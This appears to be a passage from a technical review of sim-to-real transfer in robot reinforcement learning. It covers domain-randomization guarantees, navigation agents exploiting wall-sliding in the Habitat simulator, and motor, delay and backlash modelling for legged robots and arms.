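| Real trials per policy | 40, from 8 starting positions | 10, from one starting position |
| Length of a trial | 4 seconds | 8 seconds |
| PPO, one simulator | 2 successes | 0 successes |
| EPOpt and SPOTA | succeeded in most trials | succeeded in most trials |
| SPOTA's final bound | 46.42 (threshold 50) | 55.14 (threshold 60) |

The plain PPO policies had solved both tasks in simulation. The reward is at most 1 per step, and training episodes lasted up to 2,000 steps on the Ball-Balancer and 2,500 on the Cart-Pole. The final bounds are therefore between 2% and 6% of the highest possible return, depending on whether one discounts later rewards.

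Mismatch between simulator and machine alone is unlikely to explain why the PPO policies did not work on the real machines, because other policies from simulators of the same kind did. To find out what the PPO policies had relied on, the researchers ran intervention tests in simulation, changing one parameter at a time and running each policy from 360 starting states per value. PPO's return fell more than the other two policies' returns when the ball's mass, its friction on the plate, or the delay on the Cart-Pole changed. All three policies were equally robust to changes in the radius of the cart's pinion, the small gear that drives it along the rail.

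Muratore and colleagues suggest that the wrong friction value may explain the failure on the Ball-Balancer. They describe how to test this by training new policies at several fixed friction values and trying each on the machine. They did not run the test because repeating it for each suspected parameter would take too long. The PPO policy probably resembles the fixed push of the sliding box, but the trials don't establish which parameter value mattered.

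On the Cart-Pole, all the policies lost more performance when moved to the real machine. The researchers blame effects between the rack and the cart's plastic pinion, which was heavily worn. None of the simulators included wear, so this would be a shared error that averaging cannot remove. They attribute much of the extra variation between trials to the separate controller that swung the pole up before each trial.

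These results are good evidence for randomizing the simulator but weak evidence for the value of SPOTA's bound, because EPOpt has no such bound and also worked in most trials. To show that the bound predicts success, the researchers would have had to compare how policies with high and low bounds performed on the hardware.

### What the bound covers

The bound applies to the distribution of simulators the designer chose. Muratore and colleagues state that the real machine must fall within that distribution and that nobody can guarantee this. The bound also takes as given the distribution's settings, such as the mean and spread of the friction values.

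Even within the distribution, the 95% confidence applies to a policy's average loss across simulators, not its loss in any one of them. The researchers write that a policy that passes has approximately a 95% chance of losing no more than the threshold in a different simulator from the same distribution, but their formula does not strictly guarantee this. A policy with an average loss of 46 could lose 400 in a few simulators and little in the rest, and the real machine might resemble one of the few.

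An earlier test used a new environment from outside the training distribution. Muratore, Treede and colleagues (2018), in *Domain Randomization for Simulation-Based Policy Optimization with Transferability Assessment*, simulated a robot arm that balances a ball on a plate. They trained policies in one physics engine, Vortex, and tested them in another, Bullet, with parameters matched as closely as possible. The learned policies did worse in Bullet, and the one trained without randomization declined the most in performance. The researchers point out that the switch violates the assumption behind the bound, because the two engines use some parameters differently. The same friction coefficient, for example, does not produce the same physics in both.

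A classical controller, the linear-quadratic regulator, did well in both engines. Engineers calculate its settings from equations of motion rather than from simulated attempts, so it could not adapt to Vortex in particular. However, its equations assume no delay, and its return dropped when the researchers added one.

### When randomized training has to transfer

Drawing more simulators reduces the sampling bias, but a policy that is best on average may still be bad in the real world. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, worked out when this cannot happen. They consider a set of M simulators and assume that one of them exactly matches the real world, though nobody knows which. They also assume that training is perfect, meaning that it finds the policy with the highest average return when each episode uses a simulator chosen at random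 from the set.

Chen and colleagues define the sim-to-real gap as the best return any policy could achieve in the real world minus the return the trained policy achieves there. Unlike the difference J_sim − J_real used so far, this gap can't be negative.

Their central argument compares the trained policy with some other policy that loses at most C in every simulator. The trained policy has at least as high an average return, so its losses across all M simulators add up to at most M·C. None of the losses is negative, so the loss in any single simulator, including the real one, is at most

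M·C.

With ten simulators and C = 3, the limit is 30. Because training maximizes the average, the policy could reach this limit by performing perfectly in nine simulators and losing 30 in the tenth, which may be the one that matches the real world.

The remaining step is to find a comparison policy with a small C, which requires memory. For instance, the robot with the sliding box could use a gentle first push to work out the friction before choosing a release speed. Chen and colleagues construct such a policy. It tries informative actions, rules out simulators that do not fit the results, and then acts optimally for the one that remains. The trained policy need not follow the same procedure, but the argument limits how much worse it can perform.

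If the simulators are clearly distinguishable, the gap grows only with the cube of the logarithm of the episode's length, H. If some are nearly alike, the robot may never find out which one it is in, and the limit is proportional to

D · √(M³ · H · log(MH)).

Here D is a limit on the average number of steps needed to get from any state to any other under a suitable policy. Ignoring the logarithm, an episode four times as long at most doubles the limit on the gap, so the limit on the loss per step falls by at least half. Chen and colleagues also prove that no method can avoid a gap of order √(DMH) in the worst case.

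The theorem requires that every state be reachable from every other. This excludes irreversible mistakes, so the theorem doesn't cover a robot that could fall off a ledge while testing the friction. Without this requirement, the gap can grow in proportion to H, the worst possible rate.

Real projects draw friction from a continuous range, so the set of simulators is infinite. The theorem then applies only if simulators close to reality make up a positive share of the distribution and the trained policy performs similarly in all of these close simulators. The main term of the bound is divided by that share, so widening the ranges until the share falls from 10% to 1% makes the term ten times as large. Ranges that are too narrow may not include the real robot's conditions.

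These guarantees are more useful for explaining why randomization can work than for setting a safety margin for a particular robot. The upper bound for distinguishable simulators contains the factor M³, where M is the number of simulators, so with a thousand simulators the factor is a billion. The SPOTA policies also do not meet the conditions for the guarantees, because their networks had no memory with which to identify the machine they were controlling.

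### Choosing the distribution with real data

Measurements from the real robot can help the designer concentrate the distribution of simulator parameters near their real values. In a review of the field, Muratore and colleagues report that methods with a fixed distribution usually perform worse on the real robot than methods that adapt it, although adapting it requires real data, which is expensive to collect. *Data-efficient Domain Randomization with Bayesian Optimization* (2020) describes an adaptive method that uses the returns of trained policies on the real robot to choose the next distribution. If a policy earns a high return only in simulation, its low return on the real robot counts against the distribution it was trained on.

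*Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) considers a distribution fitted in advance to a fixed set of real measurements. According to the paper, earlier theory had left open whether the fitted distribution approaches the real dynamics as the data grow, and how much it shrinks the gap compared with drawing all candidates equally often.

More precise results exist for linear-quadratic control, where the next state is a linear function of the current state and action, and the cost is quadratic. *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2025) analyses randomization over a distribution of simulated systems centred on an estimate from real trajectories. With a suitable spread, the method uses data as efficiently as any method can, up to a constant factor. Designing a controller for the estimate alone is a strong alternative. Experiments suggest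 that randomization does better when data are scarce, but the proven bound does not show a clear advantage.

*Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems* (2026) presents an algorithm that lowers the average cost over a sample of systems at every step and keeps the controlled systems stable. Under an additional condition, it converges to the best controller for the sample. This would supply the reliable optimizer that SPOTA lacked, at least for linear systems. It does not remove the simulation optimization bias, which is present even when the optimizer finds the exact best policy for the sample. Guarantees for finite data and an extension to nonlinear systems, such as the two balancing machines, are left to future research.

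## Navigation agents that slid along walls

The trials on the two balancing machines did not show which simulator parameter the failed policies had relied on. In indoor navigation, researchers traced a similar problem to a single on/off setting in Habitat, a simulator that renders 3D scans of real buildings. The setting let a virtual robot slide along a wall after hitting it. In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2020) found that trained agents used this sliding to take routes no physical robot could follow.

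The researchers discovered the sliding while studying whether a navigation method that beats another in simulation will also beat it on a robot. Nobody knew, even though research groups were competing in contests held entirely in simulation, such as the 2019 Habitat Challenge.

### The task, the score and the slide

In *PointGoal navigation*, an agent starts in a building it has never seen and has to reach a point given by its distance and direction. It has a camera and an accurate reading of its own position, but no map. Kadian and colleagues gave it four actions: turn left 30°, turn right 30°, move forward 25 cm, and stop. An attempt succeeds if the agent stops within 20 cm of the goal. The researchers capped each attempt at 200 steps and 40 collisions.

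The usual score is *success weighted by path length*, or SPL. For N attempts,

SPL = (1/N) · Σ Sᵢ · Lᵢ / max(Pᵢ, Lᵢ),

where Sᵢ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, Lᵢ is the length of the shortest possible route, and Pᵢ is the length of the route the agent took. An agent that reaches the goal by a 10 m route when the shortest is 8 m scores 0.8 for that attempt.

When a forward move would have ended inside a wall, Habitat slid the agent along the wall. Many simulators and game engines do this by default because it makes movement smooth for human users. Habitat then measured the step as a straight line from its start to its end, even if that line cut through the wall.

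Suppose an agent is commanded to move 25 cm and pushes into a wall at an angle of 60°, 5 cm from where the wall ends. In a simplified version of the sliding rule, the agent slides half a centimetre along the wall for each centimetre it pushes. The first 10 cm of the command therefore move it 5 cm to the corner, and it travels the other 15 cm freely. Its path is 20 cm long, but the simulator records 18 cm, the length of a straight line from start to finish that cuts through the corner of the wall.

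That saving is modest, and the agent probably gained more from not having to stop, turn and steer around the obstacle. So in Habitat, pushing into a wall was correlated with progress towards the goal. The real robot was a LoCoBot, a small wheeled machine whose bump sensors force it to stop on contact, so it can't move forward by pushing into a wall. The agents were still heading for the intended spot, so it is debatable whether sliding counts as a wrong goal.

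### 810 runs in one room

Kadian and colleagues trained nine models by reinforcement learning, each for 500 million steps. The models used depth images, colour images, or depth estimated from colour. The researchers tested them on a robot in a 6.5 by 10 m room that was not used in training. They set up three layouts with increasing numbers of tall cardboard boxes and marked five routes in each. They ran every model three times on every route, for a total of 405 runs, which took 40.5 hours at about six minutes each. They also scanned each layout, loaded the scans into the Habitat simulator and repeated the runs there, bringing the total to 810.

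Each model i then has a simulated score sᵢ and a real score rᵢ. The *sim-vs-real correlation coefficient* (SRCC) is the ordinary Pearson correlation between the two:

SRCC = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(rᵢ − r̄) / √[Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² · Σ(rᵢ − r̄)²],

where s̄ and r̄ are the averages over the models. A value near 1 means that models with higher simulated scores also tend to score higher on the robot. A value near 0 means that the simulator is no help in choosing between them. The coefficient does not measure the size of the sim-to-real gap. A simulator that overstated every model's score by exactly 0.2 would have a perfect SRCC of 1.

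With the 2019 challenge settings, the SRCC was 0.18 for success and 0.603 for SPL. Turning off sliding in the test simulator raised it to 0.844 and 0.875. Among the 36 possible pairs of the nine models, the number whose SPL order was reversed between simulation and reality fell from 9 to 5. The researchers did not retrain any model or repeat any real run, and both settings had zero motor noise, so the sliding setting alone produced the change.

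The correlation of 0.18 is less bad than it looks, however, because all but one of the models succeeded in nearly every simulated run with sliding on. That left hardly any differences between them to correlate with the wide range of success rates on the robot. Sliding made the simulated test too easy to tell the models apart, whether or not a particular model depended on sliding.

The improved figures are probably somewhat inflated too. Kadian and colleagues chose the settings from 22 combinations, with sliding on or off at each of eleven levels of motor noise, then reported the correlation for the same nine models they had used to make that choice. This introduces the same bias as picking the highest-scoring policy. They had a physical reason to turn sliding off, which reduces this concern. The choice of zero noise is harder to defend, because no real robot moves exactly as commanded. They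 suspect that their ready-made noise model did not fit their robot.

The sample of nine models is also small. By a standard approximation, the 95% confidence interval is roughly −0.55 to 0.75 for the correlation of 0.18, and 0.41 to 0.97 for the correlation of 0.844. Testing a new set of models in a second room would have been a natural check.

### What the nine models had learned

The researchers also ran the models with sliding on and off in simulated buildings from Gibson, a collection of scanned homes, offices and other furnished spaces. Switching sliding on and off amounts to an intervention test. The table gives SPL.

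| Sensor | Sliding in training | Noise in training | Real robot | Gibson, sliding on | Gibson, sliding off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Depth | off | 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| Depth | off | 1.0 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| Depth | on | 0 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.35 |
| Estimated depth | off | 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Estimated depth | off | 1.0 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| Estimated depth | on | 0 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.32 |
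| Colour | off | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| Colour | off | 1.0 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| Colour | on | 0 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.36 |

Models trained with sliding lost 0.27 on average when it was turned off, and the depth model fell from 0.66 to 0.35. But the models trained without sliding also lost 0.17 on average. Any agent that sometimes bumps into furniture does better if it can slide off, so part of the loss comes from the task being harder without sliding.

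The colour model trained with sliding shows the pattern expected if it had learned to exploit sliding. It did better than the other two colour models with sliding on, but with sliding off it only matched one and did worse than the other. The depth model trained with sliding never did better than the other depth models.

Motor noise complicates the comparison because the three models trained with sliding had none in training, while the other six had some. Among those six, the loss was larger with more noise, averaging 0.12 at the lower level and 0.23 at the higher. If that trend continued down to zero noise, the models trained with sliding should have lost the least, but they lost the most. This suggests that they did depend on sliding. However, two noise levels are weak evidence of a trend, and the study included no model trained with neither noise nor sliding.

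Kadian and colleagues write that policies that exploit sliding "fail disastrously in the real world", but on the real robot the three models trained with sliding averaged 0.61, against 0.55 for the other six. The colour model trained with sliding scored 0.61, compared with 0.33 and 0.44 for the colour models trained without it. The models trained with sliding may have done well because the test room was simple. In a simulated copy of the room, the depth model trained with sliding lost only 0.07 when sliding was turned off, compared with 0.31 in the Gibson buildings. The real robot was never tested in a cluttered home.

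The study shows that agents took shortcuts a real robot could not take, and that a simulator with sliding poorly predicted how these nine models would perform in reality, but it does not show that training with sliding produces a worse robot.

### Agents that got stuck

Bigazzi, Landi and colleagues (2021), at the University of Modena and Reggio Emilia, saw the behaviour fail on hardware. In *Out of the Box*, they trained agents in Habitat for a LoCoBot and noticed that the agents tended to run into obstacles and slide along them instead of avoiding them. The reward penalized collisions, but evidently not enough to outweigh the progress made by sliding. On the real robot, the agents tended to get stuck when they tried the same move.

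Bigazzi and colleagues changed the simulator so that an agent touching an obstacle had to turn away before it could move forward. They also added camera noise and matched the simulated camera to the real one. Over 50 runs in an office, the resulting agent succeeded 60% of the time. It bumped into something in 60% of runs, and 14% ended because the robot was stuck or had used up its 300 steps. On the hardest route, out of one room and into the next doorway on the same side of the corridor, it succeeded in 20% of runs and hit something in all of them. They give no figures for an agent trained with sliding, so the benefit of their fix is unknown.

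Other papers also turned sliding off, including *ObjectNav Revisited* (2020), which sets out how to evaluate agents that search for objects. But Habitat still had it on by default in 2025, and some published code left it that way. *What does really matter in image goal navigation?* (Monaci, Weinzaepfel and Wolf, 2025) provided the controlled comparison that had been missing. Its agents received a photograph taken at the goal and had to stop within 1 m of it. The researchers trained two kinds of agent, each once with sliding on and once with it off, and kept the other conditions the same. One was a small network trained by reinforcement learning alone. The other started with a vision network that had already learned to work out the relative position of two camera views. The table shows their success rates in simulation.

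| Sliding in training | Sliding in the test | Small network | Pre-trained vision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| on | on | 83.6% | 90.5% |
| off | off | 31.7% | 81.7% |
| on | off | 54.6% | 59.5% |
| on, then more training with it off | off | 65.7% | 79.6% |

Both agents trained with sliding came to depend on it and did much worse without it. Most of their failures were time-outs. The agent with the small network typically ran out of time because it was stuck far from the goal, probably from trying to slide.

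Yet the small network trained with sliding beat the one trained without it, 54.6% to 31.7%, in the test without sliding. Monaci and colleagues suggest that an agent that cannot slide keeps getting stuck early in training, rarely sees the goal, and so learns little about comparing what it sees with the photograph. The advantage of sliding disappeared for the agent with pre-trained vision, which already had this skill. The same effect might explain the good real-world score of Kadian and colleagues' colour model, though nobody has tested this on a robot. Judging free space is harder from colour than from a depth image, so that model had more to gain from easier training.

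An agent can therefore learn both a bad habit and a useful skill from an unrealistic setting. When tested without sliding, the small network did best if it had first trained with sliding and then trained further without it.

### Less physics, better transfer

*Rethinking Sim2Real* (Truong, Rudolph and colleagues, 2022) argued that for navigation it can be better to leave most of the physics out of the simulation, although one might expect better physics to remove shortcuts that exploit bad physics.

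They trained policies for four-legged robots in two kinds of simulation. In both, the policy receives a depth image once per second and outputs a forward, sideways and turning speed. The *dynamic* simulation passes these speeds to a leg controller, which sets the joint torques 240 times per second while a physics engine computes the contacts with the floor. The *kinematic* simulation places the robot where these speeds would take it, without moving its legs. On the real Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics, the manufacturer's own controller turns the speeds into steps. The researchers could not have simulated this controller accurately because its code is closed.

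They tested the policies in a large office lobby that was not in the training data. Each row of the table covers 15 runs, from three separately trained policies on five routes. A near-collision means that Spot came within 20 cm of an obstacle.

| Training | Success | SPL | Actions per run | Near-collisions per run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dynamic, Habitat | 40% | 0.28 | 107.9 | 41.2 |
| Dynamic, iGibson (a second simulator) | about 67% | 0.47 | 76.8 | 12.9 |
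| Kinematic, Habitat | 100% | 0.83 | 26.4 | 3.1 |
| Kinematic, Habitat, with measured noise | 100% | 0.89 | 22.7 | 2.8 |

One of the two explanations Truong and colleagues give is overfitting to the simulated physics. The simulated legs could become unstable at high speed, so the dynamic policies learned to command low speeds. The real Spot walks stably at the higher speeds, so going slowly only wasted time. The spurious correlation was between speed and instability, and it taught the policies to avoid a danger that existed only in the simulator. Unlike sliding, it gave them no undeserved reward.

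More generally, each effect added to a simulator is another regularity that a policy can learn to rely on and that the designer has to model correctly. Jakobi used similar reasoning for his two-corridor maze, but he added random variation, whereas Truong and colleagues left the difficult part to a controller that already worked.

The difference on Spot could also be due largely to the kinematic simulation's speed, which allowed more training. In a comparison on a smaller robot, kinematic policies trained for 500 million steps in three days, while dynamic policies trained for only 50 million in seven. Separating the two causes would require testing, in the same lobby, a kinematic policy with as little training as the dynamic ones, and the real-world trials did not include one.

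Tests in simulation give some support to the overfitting explanation. A dynamic policy for that smaller robot, the A1, succeeded in 49.8% of runs in Habitat, where it had trained, but only 22.3% in iGibson, although both simulators use the same physics engine. The kinematic policies' success rates fell less between simulators. Still, a policy with little training may be fragile for reasons unrelated to physics.

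The kinematic simulator also handled walls correctly, leaving the robot where it was if a move would have ended in a collision. This simulator was less detailed than the dynamic one, but it did not have the error that Kadian and colleagues' agents had exploited.

Truong and colleagues limit their claim to tasks that a policy can control through high-level commands, on robots with a reliable built-in controller. They still consider accurate physics essential for learning to walk or to handle objects with fingers.

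### A motion model measured on the robot

Spot's policy made one decision per second. In *Learning to navigate efficiently and precisely in real environments* (2024), Bono, Poirier and colleagues wanted a wheeled robot to make three per second and to keep moving while its network computed the next command. At that rate, the robot's acceleration and deceleration matter. The researchers drove the robot along prepared trajectories, fitted a motion model with eight parameters to its responses to commands, and added the model to Habitat.

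An agent trained without the motion model, in a simulator where every change of speed was instantaneous, reached its goal in 98% of runs there. With the motion model switched on, it succeeded in 0.8% of runs, while an agent trained with the model succeeded in 97.4% of the same test runs. The first agent had learned to rely on commands taking effect at once. The researchers describe it as disoriented and constantly crashing, which makes this a capability failure.

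The gain on the real robot was smaller. The agent trained with the motion model completed 8 of 20 office routes, compared with 4 for the agent without it. The agent with the motion model had completed all 20 in a simulated copy of the office. Further training on a scan of the building raised its total on the real robot from 8 to 11. A conventional planner with a ready-made map completed 16 but collided far more often, and the success rate does not account for collisions.

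Bono and colleagues also noticed that when the robot got stuck briefly in a doorway, the agent tended to give up on that door and look for another route. They suspect that such blockages are rare in simulation, so the agent had learned to treat a blocked passage as permanently closed. They worked around this by wiping the agent's memory every ten seconds.

These results are compatible with the case for simulating less physics. Bono and colleagues also left out forces and friction, and added only the lag they had measured between command and movement. Truong and colleagues' most efficient policies had trained with noise taken from measurements of Spot's movements. In both studies, it helped to model how the real robot responds to the policy's commands, without modelling the robot's machinery.

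In a follow-up, *Reasoning in visual navigation of end-to-end trained agents*, Janny, Poirier and colleagues (2025) analysed 262 runs on a real robot to study what such agents learn. *Foundation Models for Robot Navigation*, a summary by NAVER LABS Europe, the laboratory behind the work, reports evidence that the agents had learned a realistic internal model of the robot's motion and used it to predict where the robot would go.

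### Other buildings, streets and mazes

Differences in motion explain only part of the gap between simulation and reality. *Navigating to Objects in the Real World* (2022) compared three kinds of system for finding household objects, with 60 runs each in six real homes. A single network trained to turn images directly into actions fell from 77% success in simulation to 23% in the real homes. A modular system, which splits the job among separate components, some of them learned, rose from 81% to 90%, and a classical system rose from 78% to 80%. The three had performed about equally in simulation, so testing only there would have missed the difference.

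Results also vary from building to building. Sadek, Bono and colleagues (2021), in *An in-depth experimental study of sensor usage and visual reasoning of robots*, trained an agent only on Gibson scans and tested it in a furnished French castle and a modern office. Its success rate rose from 73% in simulation to 100% in the real castle, but fell from 100% to 50% in the office. With only ten or eleven routes per building, chance can shift these figures a lot. Agents that also trained on a scan of the building succeeded in 91% of real runs in the castle and 100% in the office.

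More recent work has moved outdoors. *UrbanVerse* (2025) built simulated streets from city-tour videos and trained a policy that drove a delivery robot 337 m through public space with no collisions and two human interventions. The robot followed satellite-positioning waypoints 10 m apart, so the policy mainly had to avoid obstacles between them.

*Robust Scene Transfer for PointGoal Navigation via Privileged Sensor Guided Contrastive Learning* (2026), a smaller project, reports that in ten trials a wheeled robot succeeded 60% of the time indoors and 40% outdoors. Most failures were collisions with kinds of obstacle absent from training, such as a low kerb. The robot also sometimes reversed near the goal. The researchers blame a misspecified reward, which penalized reversing and turning equally, so backing up could incur a smaller total penalty than turning round.

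In a real maze built for *Beyond Specialization* (2026), one policy drove into the same dead end twice and never reached the goal. A policy with a recurrent memory entered that dead end once, looked briefly into another, and then went straight to the goal.

Few of these trials isolate which regularity in the simulator caused a failure, as researchers could do for sliding by switching it on and off. *NavRL++* (2026) notes that little work on navigation has systematically examined how differences between simulator and reality affect the deployed robot.

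## Walking robots, simulated motors and ground contact

Truong and colleagues used a controller that already worked to move Spot's legs. A policy that learns to walk without one must send new targets to the joints many times a second. How each target moves the body depends on a motor, usually a gearbox, and the foot's contact with the floor. Simulators simplify all of these.

### What a walking policy can rely on

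| In a simple simulator | What a policy could gain | What the real robot does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Motors deliver any commanded torque at once | Very fast corrections, including vibrating legs | Torque builds up late and levels off at high current |
| Readings and commands arrive without delay | Stiff, abrupt balancing that stays stable | Corrections come late and the legs oscillate |
| Gears have no play (backlash) | Tiny reversals that place a foot exactly | The motor crosses the gap before the leg moves |
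| Friction has one fixed value | Push-offs right at the limit of grip | The foot slips on a smoother floor |
| Feet meet the ground at a point or through a stiff spring | Sliding feet and exactly timed steps | Feet stick, slip and bounce, and land early or late |

The table lists opportunities, and it takes an experiment to show that a policy used one.

Delay is the easiest of these to work out on paper. A joint controller typically pulls a joint towards its target with a torque

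τ = −k·q − d·q̇,

where q is the joint's distance from the target angle, q̇ is its speed, k is the stiffness and d the damping. If the angle reading is T seconds old, the controller acts on roughly q − T·q̇ instead of q, and the torque becomes

τ ≈ −k·q − (d − k·T)·q̇.

The delay T reduces the damping d by k·T, where k is the stiffness. With illustrative values of k = 50 and d = 1, a delay of 20 milliseconds removes all the damping. With a longer delay, each swing is larger than the last unless friction stops it. In a simulator with no delay, a policy can correct its balance with any stiffness without losing damping, and it may get more reward for stiffer corrections.

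One degree of play in the hip gears lets the foot of a 55 cm leg move by almost a centimetre.

### The Minitaur: motors, delay and fewer sensors

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Sim-to-Real*, corrected several of these errors for the Minitaur, the small four-legged robot that Ibarz and colleagues also used. It has eight motors, two per leg, which drive the legs without gears. The reward was the distance covered minus a small penalty for energy use. The policy learned a slow walk in the standard version of the Bullet simulator, but the real robot fell immediately when it ran that policy.

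One cause was that Bullet chooses a simulated motor's force so that the joint's angle and speed satisfy the controller's equation at the end of the time step. The real robot's controller has only the current angle and speed. In effect, the simulated motor uses a reading from one time step ahead, so it stays stable at high stiffness settings that make the real one oscillate.

Tan and colleagues replaced this with the equations of an electric motor,

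I = (V − K·q̇) / R, τ = K·I,

where V is the applied voltage, I the current, q̇ the motor's speed, and K and R constants from the manufacturer. A turning motor generates an opposing voltage K·q̇, which leaves less torque at high speed. Even with this model, controllers that worked in simulation left the real Minitaur sinking to the floor or unable to lift its feet. The equation makes torque proportional to current, but in real motors the torque levels off. The researchers added a curve that does the same.

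The delay was measured by sending a motor a brief signal spike and timing how long the resulting movement took to appear in the sensor readings. The delay was 3 milliseconds on the small processor that runs the joint controllers, and typically 15 to 19 milliseconds on the computer that runs the policy. The improved simulator delayed its sensor readings to match these measurements.

They also randomized ten quantities, including mass, battery voltage, delay and friction, and shoved the simulated robot at regular intervals. They drew the friction coefficient μ from 0.5 to 1.25, the typical range for rubber feet on carpet. On flat ground, friction limits the robot's horizontal acceleration to μg, which is 4.9 m/s² at the bottom of this range and 12.3 m/s² at the top. A push-off that needs 12.3 m/s² would slip on many of the simulated floors.

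In the improved simulator, a gallop emerged without an example to copy. It reached 1.34 m/s in simulation and 1.18 m/s on the robot. A trot, for which the researchers supplied a basic rhythm, reached 0.50 m/s in simulation and 0.60 m/s on the robot. The learned gallop used 35% less power than the manufacturer's hand-tuned gait at about the same speed, and the learned trot used 23% less.

To find out which simulator improvements mattered for the trot, the researchers trained 100 controllers per condition and ran the three with the highest simulated return on the robot, three times each. Controllers trained in the standard simulator did well in simulation but badly on the robot, even when training included random shoves. With both the motor model and the delay added, simulated and real returns were similar. Leaving out either one produced controllers that did not work on the robot. Choosing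 the top three by simulated return introduces selection bias, so the gap between simulated and real returns may have been smaller for a typical controller.

This is good evidence of a mismatch but not of exploitation. The standard simulator's motors seem to have been overdamped, which probably explains why the first gait was so slow. An error that slows the robot down lowers its return. Some policies may still have gained from the motors' access to future readings. Running the hand-tuned gaits in both simulators would have helped to settle whether they did, but the published comparison with those gaits covers only the real robot.

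The sensor readings are a better candidate for a spurious correlation. Some trotting policies received twelve readings: the body's tilt and rate of tilt in two directions, plus the eight motor angles. Others received only the four tilt readings. The policies with twelve got more reward in simulation but less on the real robot, a reversal that the definition of a spurious correlation requires. Tan and colleagues think that with more readings, the combinations on the real robot are less likely to resemble those in training.

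The extra return did not necessarily come from a simulator error, because knowing the motor angles could help even under perfect physics. The galloping policy used all twelve numbers and transferred well. For the trot, four numbers with randomization worked best. In all nine runs with that combination, the robot covered more than three metres and stayed upright to the end, about six seconds. In simulation, randomization made returns steadier but lower on average.

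### Backlash added on purpose

On a real robot, all the simulator's errors act at once. In 2018, Golemo, Ali Taïga and colleagues isolated one of them in *Sim-to-Real Transfer with Neural-Augmented Robot Simulation* by building pairs of simulators that differed only in backlash, or play in the joints. They worked with arms rather than legs, adding play to one joint of an arm that pushes a cylinder, two joints of an arm that reaches for a point, and three joints of an arm that strikes a ball towards a goal.

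Policies trained without backlash (play in the gears) did poorly when tested with it, although policies trained with it could do the tasks. Small changes to other joint and limb parameters did not affect the results. This amounts to an intervention test showing that the policies depended on gears without play, but not that they gained from them, since perfect gears may make the task easier for any controller.

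The researchers then treated the simulator with backlash as if it were the real robot and learned a correction. They ran the same actions in both simulators, recorded how the next states differed, and trained a neural network with memory to predict the difference. During training, the corrected next state was

ŝ′ = s′_sim + φ,

where s′_sim is the state from the simulator without backlash and φ is the network's correction. The network needs memory because the current joint angle does not reveal on which side of the gap the gears are resting. On the pushing task, a little over 100 recorded attempts were enough to match a policy trained directly with backlash, which had needed 3,000 to 4,000.

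In the striking task, a different policy, trained in a network that predicted the next state without a physics engine, scored higher. It had learned a single movement that knocked the ball away wherever the goal was, which the researchers call reward hacking. The policy earned its high score in the simulator with backlash, under the dynamics it was meant for, so the problem was probably a misspecified reward rather than simulator exploitation. The policy trained with the correction aimed in the right direction but hit the ball too softly, because the recordings contained too few contacts with the ball.

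Golemo and colleagues also tried the method on a cheap real arm that had to touch a moving shield with a pencil. They used about half an hour of recorded movement to correct the simulator, and policies trained in the corrected simulator scored significantly better than those trained in the uncorrected one. Policies trained directly on the real arm did worst. The hit detector missed some touches, and the pencil kept getting stuck.

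### ANYmal: a network fitted to the motors

Equations were enough to model the Minitaur's motors, but not those of ANYmal, a 32 kg four-legged robot with twelve joints. Each of ANYmal's motors drives the leg through gears and a spring, and three controllers in succession turn a target angle into torque, current and voltage. An earlier set of equations for this system had nearly a hundred parameters. In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019) kept the standard equations for the body and limbs but modeled the motors with a small neural network.

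1. They moved the feet along wave-shaped paths at 1 to 25 cycles per second, touching and leaving the ground, while someone pushed the robot about. Less than four minutes of this gave over a million measurements.
2. They trained the network to predict a joint's torque from its speed and its distance from the target angle, each taken now, 10 milliseconds ago and 20 milliseconds ago.
3. They trained the walking policy in a simulator in which this network stood in for every motor.

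The network's predictions were off by an average of 0.74 Nm on recordings held back from training, compared with 3.55 Nm for a model of an ideal motor that delivers any torque instantly. The errors rose to 0.97 and 5.74 Nm on recordings of the finished policies. The ideal model's error grew proportionally more, so the increase probably reflects faster movement, and there is no sign that the policies had learned to exploit the network's errors.

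When the recordings covered too narrow a range of frequencies, the simulated robot oscillated unnaturally even during training. The fluid model for the robotic fish had the same weakness.

The real ANYmal ran at 1.5 m/s, compared with 1.58 m/s in simulation. The previous record was 1.2 m/s. Using the same training procedure, Hwangbo and colleagues also trained one policy with ideal motors and another with a motor model they had tuned by hand for more than a week. Neither policy could take a single step on the real robot. The legs shook violently, probably because the simulators did not represent the delays properly.

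The experiment shows a mismatch between simulation and the real robot, but it doesn't show that the policy learned to shake because shaking increased its reward in simulation. Shaking can also first appear on the real robot, when a delay turns a smooth correction into an oscillation.

The successful policies kept working for more than three months, even though during that time the robot became about 2 kg heavier in some configurations and got a new drive with a spring three times as stiff. This unplanned intervention test on the motors suggests that the policies didn't depend closely on the exact motor behaviour the network had learned.

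### Penalties for unrealistic motion

Besides the motor network, Hwangbo and colleagues used a reward that subtracted penalties for torque, joint speed, a tilted body, feet swinging too close to the ground, feet sliding while touching it, and changes in torque from one step to the next. Such penalties are common in training for legged robots, and they are partly a remedy for simulator errors. If a shortcut gains g in reward from an error and incurs c more in penalties than an ordinary gait, training reinforces it only while g > c, so engineers raise c until the motion looks right.

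ANYmal's motor network receives readings 10 milliseconds apart, so it may miss behaviour above 100 Hz. Hwangbo and colleagues write that the smoothness penalty partly makes up for this by discouraging abrupt changes in the policy's output. But the error stays in the simulator, and the simulated return gives little information about the motor model's accuracy at high frequencies because the policy rarely produces commands that fast. An engineer who later relaxes the penalty to get a more agile robot may expose the error again.

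Some penalties would make sense even in a perfect simulator, since real motors overheat and real batteries run down. To test whether a penalty is instead compensating for a simulator error, one could correct the suspected error and train again without the penalty. If the sliding or shaking disappears, the penalty had been compensating for that error. The experiment with ideal motors is a partial test. Its policies were trained with the same smoothness penalty and still shook on the real robot, so the penalty could not replace an accurate motor model.

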